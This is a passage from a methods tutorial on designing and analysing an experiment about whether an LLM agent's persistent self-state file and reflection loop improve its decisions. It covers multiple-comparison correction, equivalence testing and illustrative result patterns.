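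Many papers redraw only the test items. *EvoViM* (2026), for example, redraws the held-out test cases and reports the variation between separately evolved agents elsewhere. That is fine if readers know that the interval excludes this variation. With a single weather history, redrawing only the probes would give a standard error of about 2.8 points when the real one is 8.9. Redrawing the histories as well wouldn't reveal the problem, because every draw would return the same history.

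Twelve histories are enough to show some variation but too few for the usual confidence interval formulas to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which standard and bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small datasets. Even with 100 independent questions, a standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The standard correction for related questions didn't solve the problem when there were few of them. A simple precaution is to replace 1.96 standard errors on each side with 2.2, the usual value for an average of 12 observations.

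A permutation test also checks the history claim. If it makes no difference whose file the agent receives, the 24 weather and timetable files are interchangeable. The experimenter shuffles them into two groups of 12 several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. This test treats the 60 probes as fixed, so its conclusion applies only to them. The two methods disagreed for some comparisons in the repair study, where Ye and colleagues followed the permutation tests because they had specified them in advance.

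### The results

Suppose the six arms score as follows:

| Arm | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No state | 40% |
| Neutral text | 42% |
| Fixed instruction | 51% |
| Another agent's state | 52% |
| Own state, frozen | 53% |
| Own state, still updating | 54% |

A reader could easily conclude from these results that each addition to the agent makes it a little better. The experimenter planned five comparisons, each between the updating arm and one other arm. The standard error is 3.7 points when the other arm has histories and 3.3 points when it doesn't, because then only the updating arm contributes variation between histories.

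| Compared with | Claim | Gap in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state | Difference and benefit | +14 | 7.6 to 20.4 | 0.00002 |
| Neutral text | Content | +12 | 5.6 to 18.4 | 0.0003 |
| Fixed instruction | Benefit over simple advice | +3 | −3.4 to 9.4 | 0.36 |
| Another agent's state | History | +2 | −5.3 to 9.3 | 0.59 |
| Own state, frozen | Loop | +1 | −6.3 to 8.3 | 0.79 |

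The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true difference were zero. With five comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be over 20%. Holm's method corrects for this. The experimenter compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that is above its threshold. Here 0.00002 is below 0.01 and 0.0003 is below 0.0125, but 0.36 is above 0.0167, so only the first two comparisons are significant. These two large gaps would also remain significant under the more cautious calculation for 12 observations.

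The correction makes effects harder to detect, and the experimenter should plan for this. The smallest of five p-values is significant only if the gap is at least 2.58 standard errors from zero, which raises the detectable effect for two arms with histories from 10 points to about 13. In the repair study, Ye and colleagues calculated that detecting a 7-point gain would take about 106 to 210 bugs on which the agent sometimes fails. At the stricter threshold for the smallest of four p-values, it would take 150 to 299.

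#### Which claims gain support

The difference claim has good support because the agents with a self-state chose the right first action more often than the plain model did, and the gap is far larger than the variation between two batches of the same arm. The content claim also has good support, because an equally long text about a museum doesn't produce the same improvement.

The benefit claim depends on what the self-state is compared with. Compared with no state, it produces 14 more good decisions per 100. Suppose reading the file and writing the reflections make each session 30% more expensive. The experimenter should have decided beforehand whether that counts as a comparable cost. The fixed instruction, though, needs only one sentence and no reflection calls, and the experiment doesn't establish that the self-state is any better.

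The results don't support the claims about history or the loop. Files from agents that had never worked on the weather library did about as well as the weather agents' own, and 20 more sessions of rewriting made no detectable difference. Most likely, all the files contain general advice about stopping to think before editing, and this advice accounts for most of the improvement. The fixed instruction scored 9 points higher than the neutral text, which fits this explanation, although the experimenter had not planned that comparison.

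### Why 3 points is neither an effect nor equality

The interval for the comparison with the fixed instruction runs from −3.4 to 9.4 points. The data are therefore compatible with no true advantage, but also with an advantage of 8 points, which might well make reflection worthwhile. They don't show that the self-state performed as well as the fixed instruction, or that it performed no better.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that failing to find a difference is no evidence of equality, because a small enough experiment never finds one. To show that two arms are practically equal, the experimenter first has to state the largest difference that wouldn't matter, called the equivalence margin. The standard method then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out both an advantage and a disadvantage larger than the margin. This is equivalent to checking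 whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses the 5% level.

The margin here is 5 points because the experimenter decided that the reflection loop is worth running only if it produces at least five more good decisions per 100 than the fixed instruction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also used 5 points. It justified the choice on the grounds that the important differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 to check that the conclusion didn't depend on the exact number. It would be a mistake to copy the 5 points without a reason that fits the task, since a difference that could be trivial when choosing a first action could be serious when deleting a user's files.

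For the fixed instruction, the 90% interval is −2.4 to 8.4 points, which extends beyond 5, so the arms are not shown to be equivalent. The interval extends 5.4 points on either side of the measured gap, so even a measured gap of zero would have failed the test. The comparisons with another agent's state and with the frozen state also fail it.

The experimenter can still report that an advantage of more than 8.4 points is unlikely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this figure an exclusion bound and distinguishes it from a finding of equivalence because it comes from the data. If experimenters could widen the margin after seeing the result, in this case to 9 points, they could claim equivalence from any inconclusive experiment.

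A larger experiment could settle the question. If the self-state and the fixed instruction are equally good, an experiment with 240 probes and 25 histories would have about an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 5 points. If the self-state is 3 points better, detecting the difference would take about 480 probes and 62 histories. That is 1,860 sessions for the weather agents alone, and few people would pay for so many to detect an advantage smaller than the minimum they had said would matter.

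### Results that would support other claims

The next table shows different scores for the same design. Its last column uses the same standard errors and the same correction for five comparisons.

| Pattern | No state | Neutral text | Fixed instruction | Another agent's state | Own, frozen | Own, updating | What gains support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 40 | 41 | 42 | 41 | 42 | 42 | None of the claims |
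| Any text helps | 40 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 54 | Difference, and benefit over no state |
| General advice helps | 40 | 42 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | Difference, content, and benefit over no state |
| Own past helps | 40 | 42 | 48 | 47 | 59 | 60 | The same, benefit over the instruction, and possibly history |
| Rewriting helps | 40 | 42 | 49 | 60 | 50 | 61 | The same, benefit over the instruction, and loop |
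| Rewriting does harm | 40 | 42 | 51 | 42 | 53 | 41 | Loop, but no benefit |

#### The pattern for the history claim

When the agents' own past helps, their files beat the timetable agents' files by 13 points, with an interval of 5.7 to 20.3. Both groups went through 30 sessions of the same kind of work, so having a file from an experienced agent isn't enough to explain the gap. The frozen files do almost as well as the updated ones, which suggests that the agents had learned whatever mattered by the end of the tenth session.

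The verdict is only "possibly" because the weather agents' files also contain facts about the weather library. To test whether those facts explain the gap, the experimenter asks someone who has read the library's code, but not the agents' files, to write a file of the same length for each of 12 new agents. If the new agents score 59%, knowledge of the library explains the gap, and the original agents' pasts were one way to acquire it. If they score 48%, the original agents' records contain something that a competent reader of the code didn't supply, such as mistakes this model tends to make. That second result would be good support for the history claim.

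#### The pattern for the loop claim

When rewriting helps, the updated files beat the files from session 10 by 11 points, with an interval no wider than 3.7 to 18.3. If the loop claim is right, the gap should also grow from session to session. The experimenter can check this by running the probes with the files saved after session 20. If the weather agents score 50% with the files from session 10, 55% with those from session 20 and 61% with those from session 30, the improvement is building up as predicted. If they had already reached 61% by session 20, the loop would have stopped adding improvement after that point.

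This pattern doesn't support the history claim, because the timetable agents' updated files work just as well. The loop seems to produce general lessons that any agent doing similar work would eventually find. This would be useful to someone building such agents, who could then use one agent's file as the starting file for all the others.

A growing gap could come from the 20 extra sessions of experience in the updated files rather than from the rewriting itself. An additional arm could test this by keeping the file from session 10 and adding a plain record of each later session, without revising anything. If that arm also reaches 61%, the agent needed the extra records but not the reflection.

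#### When the loop does harm

In the last row of the table, the files from session 10 are useful and further rewriting ruins them. An experimenter who ran only the no-state and updating arms would have found a gap of 1 point and concluded that a self-state makes no difference. The frozen arm shows that the agents had good files before they rewrote them. The experimenter can then read the saved revisions in order, find the session in which the useful lessons disappeared, and test the file saved just before that session.
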